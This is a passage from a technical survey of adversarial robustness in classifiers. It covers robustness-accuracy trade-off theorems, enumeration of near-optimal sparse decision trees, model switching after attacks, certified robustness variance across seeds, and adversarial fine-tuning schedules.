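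The theorem bounds the distance between regions but not the error rate, because the number of answers that change when a boundary moves depends on how many inputs it crosses. Under the theorem's conditions, though, the two are related. Near the boundary of $A_0$, both labels are almost equally likely, so switching the answer there reduces accuracy only slightly. If the boundary moves by a distance $t$, standard error in the bounded region rises by an amount of order $t^2$. For a smooth boundary, the increase is therefore of order $\varepsilon^2$, much like the increase in error from the first steps away from the ordinary fit in linear regression.

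A small move also doesn't imply that the new classifier is robust. If many inputs lie near the boundary, even the best robust classifier will fail on many of them.

### A loss that unlimited data does not remove

Another theorem from October 2026, in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), seems to contradict this. It concerns a simplified version of the transformer, the architecture behind language models. The model reads labelled examples of a task in its prompt and then classifies a new input without changing its parameters. In every task, the two classes are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, but each task rotates the data differently. The attacker can move the new input a limited Euclidean distance, less than the length of $\mu$.

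With enough layers, training tasks and examples in the prompt, an adversarially trained transformer approaches the lowest robust error that any classifier could achieve, even on tasks it has never seen. Its weights for a task, before the rotation, point in the direction

$$h_\tau = (\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu,$$

where $\tau$ increases with the budget and is zero when there is no attacker. As in ridge regression, low-variance directions lose the most weight. The most accurate classifier has weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so with unlimited data the transformer gives up

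$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}\big) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\cdot h_\tau}{\sqrt{h_\tau^\top\Sigma h_\tau}}\right)$$

of standard accuracy. Kumano proved that this loss is positive for every nonzero budget if $\mu$ has components along directions with at least two different variances. If all those variances are equal, $h_\tau$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ point the same way and the loss is zero. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues is an example of the second case, which is why unlimited data removes the cost there.

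The two features in the previous section's classification example have means of 1 and 0.1 and unequal standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. With a Euclidean budget of 0.15, the ordinary fit has 99.8% standard and 75.7% robust accuracy, while the most robust classifier has 98.4% standard and 96.2% robust accuracy. Neither more data nor a more flexible model would recover the lost 1.3 points of standard accuracy, since no classifier of any kind is more robust here.

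Kumano's experiments with standard transformers on photographs also showed a loss of accuracy, but they can't show whether it has the same cause.

### When the theorems agree

Both theorems from October 2026 hold for this two-feature example. Kumano describes a fixed budget, where the loss of standard accuracy depends on the budget but not on the amount of data. Morris and colleagues describe what happens as the budget shrinks while the distribution stays fixed. In the example, lowering the budget from 0.15 to 0.015 reduces the tilt of the best boundary from 46 degrees to 1 degree, and the loss of standard accuracy from 1.3 points to less than 0.01.

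The budget also explains the conflict in the Tsipras construction. Morris and colleagues attribute it to linear classifiers, but the bound derived above holds for every classifier, so more complex ones can't resolve it. The conflict arises because the attacker can move each weak feature by $2\eta$, the full distance between the class means. If the budget were 0.003 instead of 0.06, the classifier that averages the weak features would have 99.7% robust accuracy, barely below its standard accuracy of 99.9%. The geometric theorem doesn't cover the original construction, because $x_1$ takes only two values, so it has no density. Even if $x_1$ were smoothed out, the theorem's bound has an unspecified constant, so it would not rule out a large loss of accuracy at a budget of 0.06.

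The separation theorem assumes that no allowed change can make an input of one class look like an input of another, while the Tsipras attack relies on such a change to 10,000 features at once. No distribution satisfies both assumptions. Where classes are separated by more than twice the largest allowed change, any remaining loss of accuracy comes from too little data, too simple a model, a search confined to the wrong family of models, or a training method that fails to find the robust model. Where classes overlap, robustness may reduce accuracy even with unlimited data and unrestricted models, but it doesn't always do so. For example, Gaussian classes with equal variances have no such loss.

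## Listing all near-optimal models and choosing among them

If a class of models is small enough, the defender can list every model within the accuracy tolerance, work out how robust each one is, and keep the most robust, without any special training method. The evidence on robustness comes mainly from sparse decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A sparse tree has few leaves, so a person can read it.

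Let $\mathcal T$ be all trees up to a chosen depth. Each tree has an objective that adds a penalty $\lambda$ per leaf to its error on the training data. The ordinary fit $\hat t$ is the tree with the lowest objective, and the near-optimal set, or Rashomon set, is

$$\mathcal R(\tau)=\{t\in\mathcal T:\ \mathrm{Obj}(t)\le \mathrm{Obj}(\hat t)+\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{Obj}(t)=\text{training error}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}.$$

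Some papers express $\tau$ as a percentage of $\mathrm{Obj}(\hat t)$. Either way, $\tau$ limits the objective, not accuracy alone. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a tree with two fewer leaves than $\hat t$ can have a training error 2 percentage points higher without using any of the tolerance, so the defender still has to check standard accuracy on separate data.

### How TreeFARMS lists the trees

There are too many possible decision trees to check each one. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4\times10^{18}$ trees of depth 4 for only 20 yes-or-no features. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gave the first method for listing all the near-optimal trees. Its algorithm, TreeFARMS, first finds the best tree and then rules out large groups of trees without building them.

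Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and $\lambda = 0.01$, so each leaf adds as much to the objective as ten errors. The best tree has four leaves and makes 160 errors, which gives an objective of 0.20. With a tolerance of 5%, the threshold is 0.21.

The search grows trees from the top. A partial tree has some finished leaves and some open ones that the search may still split. At best, the open leaves will make no errors. If a partial tree has three leaves and its finished leaf makes 190 errors, its objective can't end up below $0.19 + 0.03 = 0.22$. TreeFARMS discards it and every larger tree that would have grown from it.

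Two refinements tighten this bound. The first accounts for training examples that have identical features but different labels, since every tree must misclassify the minority of each such group. If the finished leaf makes 165 errors, the basic bound is 0.195 and the partial tree is kept. But if the open leaves contain 20 of these unavoidable errors, the bound rises to 0.215 and the tree is discarded. The second refinement is to look one split ahead. Each further split adds at least 0.01, so once the bound exceeds 0.20, no larger tree grown from this one can qualify.

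Different sequences of tests can lead the same examples to the same point in a tree. TreeFARMS treats each such group of examples as one subproblem and solves it only once. It then reads out the near-optimal trees from the top down, with a maximum objective for each subproblem:

1. If a single leaf fits within the maximum, add it to the list.
2. Split the examples on each feature in turn, and skip the split if the lower bounds of the two sides add up to more than the maximum.
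3. List the subtrees for the left side, allowing them whatever the right side's lower bound leaves over, and do the same for the right side.
4. Combine the two lists and keep every pair whose objectives add up to no more than the maximum.

The algorithm saves memory by grouping subtrees with the same objective value. There are only about as many possible objective values as training examples, but there can be far more trees. If 1,000 subtrees on the left share one value and 2,000 on the right share another, a single stored pair represents two million trees. Even so, the full set can be too large to store. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting who will be arrested within two years of release, Xin and colleagues report $10^{12}$ trees within 15% of the best at $\lambda = 0.005$. In such cases the defender can draw a random sample from the set.

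### Listing the best trees first, or most of them faster

TreeFARMS requires the defender to choose the tolerance in advance. It also doesn't produce the trees in order of quality, so the best ones may be missing if the search runs out of time. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems with SORTD, an algorithm that lists the trees from the lowest objective upward.

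For each side of a split, SORTD keeps a list of subtrees sorted from best to worst. The best combination uses the first entry from each list. The next best must replace one of these with the second entry on its list, so the algorithm compares those two options, takes the better one and saves the other for later. It computes new subtrees only when it needs them. At the bottom of the tree, it counts how often each pair of features occurs together in each class, which gives the errors of every depth-two tree without splitting the data again. SORTD was up to 100 times faster than the previous state of the art.

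The ordering helps a defender who wants to give up as little accuracy as possible. They can go down the list, compute each tree's robust accuracy, and stop at the first one that meets their target. If they continue and note every tree with higher robust accuracy than all the trees before it, they get the trade-off curve for the class, with the objective in place of standard risk.

Both algorithms can take exponential time per tree in the worst case. PRAXIS, the method of Heile and colleagues, avoids this by accepting an incomplete list. For each possible split, it quickly builds one good tree on each side and drops the split if their combined objective exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.21 and the quick trees reach 0.215, but the best possible trees would reach 0.205. PRAXIS would miss every tree that begins with this split, while TreeFARMS would keep the split. The running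 time of PRAXIS is at most proportional to $|\mathcal R|\,n\,k^3d^3$ for $n$ examples, $k$ features and depth $d$, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of trees in the complete set.

In experiments, PRAXIS regularly recovered almost all of the near-optimal trees. That is reassuring for someone who wants a typical one, but less so for someone who wants the most robust one, which could be among the few it missed.

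### Does the list contain robust trees?

Once the defender has the list, measuring each tree's robustness is straightforward. Each leaf covers a box of inputs, so the defender can find the smallest change that moves an input into a leaf with a different answer. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves to check. The result is exact for the inputs tested, whereas attacks on a neural network give only an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

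The alternative is to build a robust tree directly. Ordinary tree-growing algorithms are greedy, meaning they pick the test that best separates the classes now and never reconsider it. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced a framework that scores each test by how well it separates the classes after an attack. If an attacker can move 30 of 100 examples across a threshold, the framework scores the test as if the attacker had put each of the 30 on the more harmful side. GROOT, from *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), is similar and has a setting that trades accuracy for robustness. Greedy algorithms can produce arbitrarily bad trees, so *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) formulates the search for the best robust tree as an exact optimization problem, which takes much longer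 to solve.

Hsu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, asked whether specialized methods are necessary to find trees that are fair, stable, robust or private. They listed the near-optimal sparse trees for several high-stakes tabular datasets and searched them for trees with these properties. On each of seven metrics, the set almost always contained a tree that matched or beat the state-of-the-art methods designed for that metric.

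This is partly expected, because the set by definition contains every tree of the permitted depth whose objective is within the tolerance, including any that a specialized method would find. On the training data, a specialized method can therefore win only by accepting a worse objective, growing a deeper tree, or using a test that was not on the list of features. The result is also evidence that giving up more accuracy does not add much robustness, since otherwise the specialized methods should have won more often.

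A tree can match the best specialized tree and still have low accuracy under attack. Hsu and colleagues (2026) attacked every near-optimal tree separately on COMPAS and two credit datasets. The trees had a depth of at most 4 and a tolerance of 0.01, and the attacker could flip one yes-or-no feature of each input. All but one of the trees lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy, so their robust accuracy was at most 40%.

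The structure of sparse trees explains much of this. Two leaves that share a parent usually give different predictions, because if they agreed, merging them would save a leaf without adding errors. An attacker who flips the feature tested at the parent therefore changes the prediction for every input that reaches either leaf. Short lists of if-then rules have a similar weakness. If the first rule tests a single feature and predicts "no", flipping that feature can trigger the rule and turn any "yes" into a "no".

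Flipping a single yes-or-no feature can also be a large attack. If the feature records whether someone has more than three previous arrests, flipping it could mean a change from three to four or from zero to twenty. Trees that fail when one feature is flipped may still withstand small changes to the original numbers. The two papers are compatible if specialized trees are also fragile under such flips, or if the 2025 comparison used milder attacks.

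### Switching models after an attack

Hsu and colleagues propose a different use for the list. A defender who discovers an attack replaces the deployed model with another near-optimal one that the attack doesn't fool. This protection, which they call "reactive robustness", requires no retraining.

The replacement has to disagree with the old model on the attacked inputs. Where two models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If $S'$ is the attacked dataset and $H_{S'}$ is that share,

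$$\big|\,\mathrm{error}_{S'}(f)-\mathrm{error}_{S'}(\hat f)\,\big|\;\le\; H_{S'}(f,\hat f).$$

If an attack cuts the old model's accuracy to 10%, a replacement can reach 70% on the same attacked inputs only by disagreeing with the old model on at least 60% of them. Two accurate models must disagree far less often on unaltered data, so most of the disagreement has to be on inputs where the models agreed before the attack.

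For linear classifiers, the protection depends on the angle between the weight vectors. A Euclidean attack with budget $\varepsilon$ on the old weights $\hat w$ moves each input by $\delta=-y\,\varepsilon\,\hat w/\|\hat w\|$. The margin of another classifier $w$ then changes by

$$y\,w\cdot\delta = -\varepsilon\,\|w\|\cos(w,\hat w).$$

At an angle of 60 degrees, the attack is half as effective on $w$ as an attack designed for $w$, and at 90 degrees it has no effect. Shifting the decision boundary without turning it leaves the angle at zero, so it gives no protection of this kind.

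Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on six datasets, using TreeFARMS to list near-optimal trees of depth up to 5. The sets contained between 100,000 and 1.5 million trees on average. They altered inputs to attack only the best tree, then measured the accuracy of all the others on those inputs. Trees whose predictions on unaltered data differed more from the best tree's tended to do better, with a rank correlation that was positive on every dataset and above 0.7 on four of them. On the other two, Adult and Bank, some trees withstood the attack even though they agreed with the best tree on every unaltered input. Disagreement on unaltered data is only a rough guide to which replacement will work.

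Switching was less effective for image classifiers. The same paper tested ten models that recognize animals in photographs and share most of their network. Their accuracy averaged 97.3% on unaltered images. An attack reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 44.0% and that of the other nine to 61.7%. Switching recovered about 18 points, but the replacements still lost about two thirds as much accuracy as the targeted model, possibly because of the shared network.

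### What happens when the attacker adapts

These experiments measure how well the new model resists an attack computed for the old one. An attacker who recomputes the attack for the new model lowers that model's margin by the full $\varepsilon\|w\|$, whatever the angle between the two models. Switching models then gives no more robustness than deploying the new model from the start.

Suppose there are ten independent features, each with mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation 0.05, and ten classifiers that each use a different feature. Each classifier is right on 97.7% of unaltered inputs.

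| Attack | Accuracy of each targeted classifier | Accuracy of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean budget of 0.15, one target | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| Euclidean budget of 0.15, two targets | 45.2% | 97.7% |
| Euclidean budget of 0.15, all ten targeted | 85.3% | none left |
| Every feature changed by up to 0.15, all ten targeted | 15.9% | none left |

After an attack on one classifier, switching to another restores accuracy completely. But if the attacker finds out which classifier is now in use, accuracy drops back to 15.9%. An attacker who doesn't know can target all ten classifiers. If the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited, the attacker has to divide the perturbation among them, and most predictions stay correct. If each feature has its own limit instead, the attacker can fool all ten at once.

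Hsu and colleagues consider an attacker who targets several models at once, and give two reasons why this is difficult. Finding a change that fools many different trees takes a lot of computation, and no such change may exist within the perturbation budget. They tested this with trees trained on 100 examples from each dataset. They selected groups of up to ten trees that differed as much as possible, then searched exhaustively for changes that fooled every tree in a group. The attack became weaker as the groups grew, and the best, average and worst accuracies under attack among the selected trees all rose.

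This supports rotating models against an attacker who has to fool all of them with one input, or who can't tell which one will answer. Rotation doesn't help against an attacker who knows the current model and needs to fool only that one. In the paper's own test of separate attacks, nearly every tree does badly. The computational argument is also tentative, because it is based on a naive search that needs exponentially more computation as the number of trees grows. A better algorithm could make the attack need much less.

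Keeping the replacement secret may not be enough either. Hsu and colleagues prove that if two datasets of size $n$ differ in $K$ examples, every tree in the near-optimal set for one is also in the set for the other once the tolerance increases by $2K/n$. This is because changing $K$ examples can raise a tree's error by at most $K/n$ and lower the best tree's objective by at most $K/n$. The defender can therefore keep using an old list after a small change in the data. But an attacker who has most of the training data and knows the settings could compute a list that includes every possible replacement. They would still have to work out which one the defender chose, but they could prepare attacks in advance.

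### The privacy cost of showing more models

Switching also exposes more models over time, each of which reveals something about the training data. A single sparse tree reveals little, because the information it can carry grows only with its number of leaves and the logarithm of the number of features, but a collection of different trees reveals more. Hsu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected distance between the average prediction of $m$ randomly chosen models and the true label probabilities in the training data. One part of the bound reflects the bias of the whole set and never disappears. The part due to disagreement between models is inside a square root, where it shrinks roughly as $1/m$.

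To measure the leak directly, they trained trees on 100 examples and ran an attack that tries to reconstruct the training data from up to 200 of those trees. The reconstruction became more accurate as the number of trees increased. It was also more accurate when the trees disagreed with one another than when they were similar to the best one, so the diversity that makes switching useful also increases the leak.

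The number of trees a defender can reveal without leaking too much depends on the data. The paper uses an illustrative limit that lets reconstruction error fall to 35% below a baseline for each dataset. For COMPAS, this permits only two trees, although robustness was still improving up to about seven. For a diabetes dataset, it permits 120, but robustness improves little beyond 12. Only models that outsiders can inspect aid reconstruction, so an organization can keep a long list internally and reveal few of them.

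These experiments are about reconstructing training data from full models. Finding out whether one person was in the data is a different attack. The stability of the near-optimal set helps defend against that attack, since adding or removing one person barely changes the set.

### Choosing among random seeds

Nobody can list all the near-optimal neural networks, but training the same network several times, changing only the random seed, gives a small sample of them. The seed is the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on handwritten digits and stopped each when it reached 99.4% standard accuracy. For 100 test images, they then used a verification program to try to prove that no change to the image within the budget could alter the network's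 answer.

| Attack budget per pixel | Average share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The networks' standard accuracy varied by only 0.057 points, but the share of images the program could certify differed by up to 83 points between the best and the worst.

The differences look smaller when expressed as budgets. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the budget. A 29-point difference between two networks therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14%, in the attack they can provably withstand. All these budgets are more than 35 times smaller than the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for digits. Picking the best of ten ordinary networks is an easy way to gain some robustness, but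 adversarial training achieves far more. Some of the variation may also come from differences in how hard the networks were to verify, since the program had five minutes per image.

Le and Cao object to picking the best seed because, they argue, it amounts to tuning a setting after the final test, and a large gain from changing a random number gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the problem. They also tested whether the advantage carries over to other images by comparing each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 for digits, but for detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on the budget.

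Fresh test data would answer the first objection. A proof about a network holds however the defender chose it. If they choose the network using one set of images and measure it on another, the second score is a fair estimate of its certified robustness on similar images. The digit results suggest that most of the advantage would remain. The Mars results are harder to interpret, because 50 images give a noisy score and ten networks give a noisy correlation. A measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. A larger test set would reduce the noise in the scores, and more seeds would reduce the noise in the correlation.

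Fresh data of the same kind would not show why one network is more robust than another, or whether it would stay more robust on different kinds of images. It also would not ensure that the next training run does as well, which matters for research on training methods. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers on certified robustness whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, none with confidence intervals. In their own experiments, results varied between seeds by up to 11.8 points on the Mars images and 28.9 on digits. Networks trained specifically for certification may vary less, but checking that would take more than one run of each method.

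The same precaution applies to a list of trees, where the defender chooses from far more candidates. On COMPAS, Hsu and colleagues had an average of 846,640 trees and about 1,440 held-out records in each of five rounds. For one tree chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the measured robust accuracy within 3.6 points of the true value with 95% confidence. To cover every tree on the list at once, the margin must be 7.8 points. A defender who picks the highest-scoring tree should allow for the larger margin or measure that tree again on records not used to choose it.

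## Experiments that fine-tune an ordinary network on attacked inputs

Nobody can list the near-optimal networks for a real image task, so a defender with a large network usually changes its weights directly. *Adversarial fine-tuning* continues training a trained network on inputs altered to fool it. The idea is almost as old as the attacks. *DeepFool* (2015) reports early experiments that continued training for five more epochs (passes through the training data) on attacked images only. Training on one-step attacks lowered test accuracy every time. Training on changes just large enough to flip each prediction could raise accuracy, but magnifying those changes too far made the networks less robust. Much of the later work has also studied how strong the attack should be, when to apply it, and which weights to change.

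### The procedure

The algorithm repeats three steps for each batch of training inputs:

1. Start with a change $\delta$ that is zero or random within the budget.
2. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any pixel that has moved further than $\varepsilon$. Do this $k$ times.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs.

For an $\ell_\infty$ budget and a learning rate $\eta$, steps 2 and 3 are

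$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction. Further steps let the attack reverse direction on pixels whose gradient has changed sign, which a one-step attack can't do. The weight update treats the input change $\delta$ as fixed, even though $\delta$ depends on the weights. This is valid if $\delta$ is the unique worst change, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss at that change. The argument doesn't hold for a weak attack, and the network may learn to resist only that attack.

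Most of the computing time in adversarial fine-tuning goes into the attack. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, fine-tuned a Swin transformer, a common image network, for 40 epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning took 2.3 hours, and adversarial fine-tuning with a seven-step attack took 13.5. Adversarially training only the last layer still took 12.0 hours, because the attack needs gradients through the whole network.

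Training on one-step attacks saves time, but networks trained this way from scratch often lose all their robustness to stronger attacks. Zhao and Bagchi found no such collapse when fine-tuning with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The one-step version took a quarter of the time and lost an average of 0.4 percentage points of robust accuracy at the smaller budget and 1.4 at the larger. However, their Swin network was already robust before fine-tuning, and they attribute the stability to its weights, so the result may not hold for an ordinary network.

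### The TRADES loss

Plain adversarial fine-tuning has no setting for how much standard accuracy to keep, apart from the budget itself. The TRADES loss of Zhang and colleagues adds one. In its usual form for networks, the defender minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's set of predicted class probabilities and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets are. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second is a penalty for predictions that an attack can change, and it doesn't use the correct label.

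The weight $\beta$ moves the model along the trade-off curve. The four linear classifiers tabulated earlier for two Gaussian classes show how, if we replace the two terms with standard error and attack exposure:

| Weights | Standard error | Attack exposure | Best of the four when β is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 40), the ordinary fit | 0.2% | 30.8% | below 0.008 |
| (4, 20) | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0.008 to 0.06 |
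| (4, 10) | 0.8% | 7.2% | 0.06 to 0.3 |
| (1, 0) | 2.3% | 2.2% | above 0.3 |

Even a tiny weight $\beta$ on exposure moves the classifier away from the ordinary fit. If the classifier could also give the same output for every input, that would become the better choice once $\beta$ was large enough, as in Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating labels.

The choice of loss can matter less than one might expect. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-B, on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than projected gradient descent alone. Plain adversarial fine-tuning gave 85.0% standard and 41.2% robust accuracy, and TRADES gave 86.2% and 41.4%. A third loss, MART, which puts more weight on misclassified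 examples, gave 75.9% standard and 44.7% robust accuracy, a loss of 9.1 points and a gain of 3.5 compared with plain adversarial fine-tuning.

### Raising the budget gradually

A pretrained network often has to learn a new task while it becomes robust. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the usual method, which fixes the attack budget from the first epoch, often failed at both. They fine-tuned six ordinary pretrained networks, two of them image encoders from image-text models, on each of five datasets covering aircraft, cars, birds, dogs and a mixture of everyday objects (Caltech), with 100 to 257 classes per dataset. Even a budget of 1/255 could lower standard accuracy by up to 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. At 4/255, the smallest drop for the two networks in this comparison was 10 points, and some networks barely learned the task.

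The training curves suggest that delayed learning is the reason. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out images rises from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation budget of 4/255, it stayed near zero until about epoch 10 of 50 on Caltech, epoch 25 on cars and after epoch 30 on aircraft. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy, with a correlation above 0.9 in absolute value. This doesn't prove that the delay lowers accuracy, because a hard task could cause both.

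Ngnawé and colleagues then removed the early attack. Their schedule trains on unaltered images until epoch $T_1 = 12$, raises the budget steadily until it reaches its full size at epoch $T_2 = 37$, and keeps it there:

$$\varepsilon(t) = \varepsilon \times \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\right)\right).$$

The results for the Swin network at 4/255 are below. The last column is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 4/255.

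| Dataset | Standard accuracy, fixed → gradual | Robust accuracy, fixed → gradual | Average over budgets, fixed → gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% → 73.8% | 4.8% → 32.0% | 6.1% → 53.8% |
| Cars | 60.2% → 84.7% | 29.7% → 43.2% | 44.7% → 66.4% |
| Birds | 72.3% → 82.3% | 41.9% → 41.6% | 57.6% → 63.8% |
| Caltech | 80.0% → 85.4% | 57.2% → 56.4% | 69.2% → 72.0% |
| Dogs | 61.9% → 72.7% | 26.9% → 24.3% | 44.2% → 48.5% |

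The schedule's gains are very large where the fixed budget had failed, but on the other datasets it mostly raises accuracy and lowers robustness a little. It raised standard accuracy in all 30 combinations of network and dataset and lowered robust accuracy in nine, by at most 5.3 points. Four of the nine were on dogs, and none was on cars or aircraft. At 8/255, the fixed budget left robust accuracy below 10% in 23 of the 30 combinations, and the schedule improved robust accuracy in 28.

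Ngnawé and colleagues chose the two turning points by looking at Swin on aircraft, the worst case, so the result for that case may be slightly inflated. But they used the same values everywhere else, and they tuned the learning rate only for the fixed budget, which should give it an advantage. A weak test attack doesn't explain the gains either, because under AutoAttack the robust accuracy of the gradual version fell only from 32.0% to 31.4% on aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on cars.

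The averaged measure, which they call expected robustness, is

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_0^{\varepsilon} \mathrm{Acc}_e\, de,$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_e$ is accuracy under the worst attack of budget $e$. It rose in every row of the table, including dogs, where robust accuracy fell. It's a sensible summary for a defender who expects attacks of many sizes, or often none. But an attacker who can use the full budget has little reason to use half of it. Against that attacker, the fixed-budget network is the better choice on dogs if the defender can accept 61.9% standard accuracy.

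Changing the schedule shows that the delay can't be the whole explanation. These are results for Swin on cars, again at 4/255:

| Unaltered images until epoch | Full budget from epoch | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
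| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

In the fourth row, the network had twelve epochs to learn the task before the attack jumped to its full budget. It lost what it had learned and never recovered, so the budget has to increase gradually as well as late. The schedule also affects the trade-off between robust and standard accuracy. Reaching the full budget at epoch 30 instead of 37 raises robust accuracy by four points and lowers standard accuracy by less than two.

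### How much of the network has to change

If a robust network lies close to the ordinary one, as in the feature-purification theorem, changing a small part of the weights might be enough to make the ordinary network robust. To test this, Wang, Ding and Wang ran one epoch of adversarial training, added up the size of each weight's gradient, and selected the 5% of weights in the main layers with the largest totals. They then fine-tuned only those weights.

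| Method, ViT-B on CIFAR-10 | Share of weights trained | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Full adversarial fine-tuning | 100% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| Selected 5% of main layers | 3.6% | 82.6% | 41.6% |
| Selected 1% of main layers | under 1% | 81.5% | 40.8% |

A network with respectable robustness can therefore share more than 96% of its weights with the pretrained one, but its robustness depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training the selected weights gave 44.4% robust accuracy under a 20-step projected gradient attack, compared with 25.4% for weights chosen by the gradients of the ordinary loss and 11.9% for a random 5%. The selection depended much less on which attack produced the gradients, as the sets chosen using four different attacks overlapped by 83% to 92%.

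Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead adds a simple correction to whole weight matrices. It trained more parameters than sparse fine-tuning but reached only 38.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, its robust accuracy fell to 4.9%, compared with 14.3% for sparse and 14.9% for full fine-tuning. Wang, Ding and Wang conclude that the changes needed for robustness are sparse rather than low-rank.

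The paper reports how many weights changed but not how far they moved, so the overall change could still be large. Leaving the other weights alone didn't protect standard accuracy, which was almost 14 points below the ordinary network's. It was also 2.5 points lower than with full fine-tuning, and about 5 points lower on two other architectures. Setting the selected weights to zero in a fully fine-tuned network cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also cut standard accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights don't serve robustness alone. The selection also changes during training, and only about half of the original weights would have been chosen again after ten epochs. The method reduces peak memory by about 15% but saves no time.

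An older method starts at the other end. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, took networks that were already robust and tried to recover some standard accuracy. For each layer $i$, they estimated how much the adversarial risk could rise if its weights $\theta^{(i)}$ changed by up to a tenth of their length:

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le 0.1\|\theta^{(i)}\|} AR(\theta + \Delta) - AR(\theta), \qquad \Delta \text{ nonzero only in layer } i.$$

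In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the most damaging change allowed to one layer's weights eliminated nearly all of the network's 53.6% robust accuracy. In another layer, the most damaging change lowered it by only 2.9 points. The researchers fine-tuned the least sensitive layer on unaltered images, then moved along the straight line between the old and new weights and chose the point with the highest standard accuracy that kept robust accuracy within 0.1 points of its original value.

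Standard accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.4% and robust accuracy stayed the same. Across nine pairs of network and dataset, the gain ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 points. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Zhu and colleagues also used test accuracy to choose the fine-tuned weights and measured robustness with only a ten-step attack.

The choice of layer mattered much less than expected from the sensitivity scores. Ordinary fine-tuning of the most sensitive layer lowered robust accuracy by only about one point, to 52.5%. The score measures the effect of the worst possible change to a layer, and brief fine-tuning with a low learning rate makes a much less harmful change. Zhu and colleagues do show that adversarial training can stop short of the trade-off curve, when slightly more accurate and equally robust networks exist nearby. But those networks recover only a small part of the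 lost accuracy. For the largest network Zhu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, the gain was 0.5 points out of a loss of nearly 8.

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) joined an ordinary network to a robust one by a curved path through weight space, trained to keep the ordinary loss low. The ordinary loss had no barrier along the path, but the adversarial loss did. A defender could therefore follow this path to the robust network through accurate networks only, but robustness would get worse before it got better. Another path might have no barrier. In the gradual schedule of Ngnawé and colleagues, the adversarial loss also rises in the first phase, while the network learns the task. It then falls to about the level reached with a fixed budget, at a much lower ordinary loss.

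### Weaker attacks on the hardest examples

The budget can also vary between examples. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked at training images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can make it misclassify. Using this smaller budget for these images during training raised standard accuracy and hardly affected the final robustness. Using it for the other images made the network much less robust.

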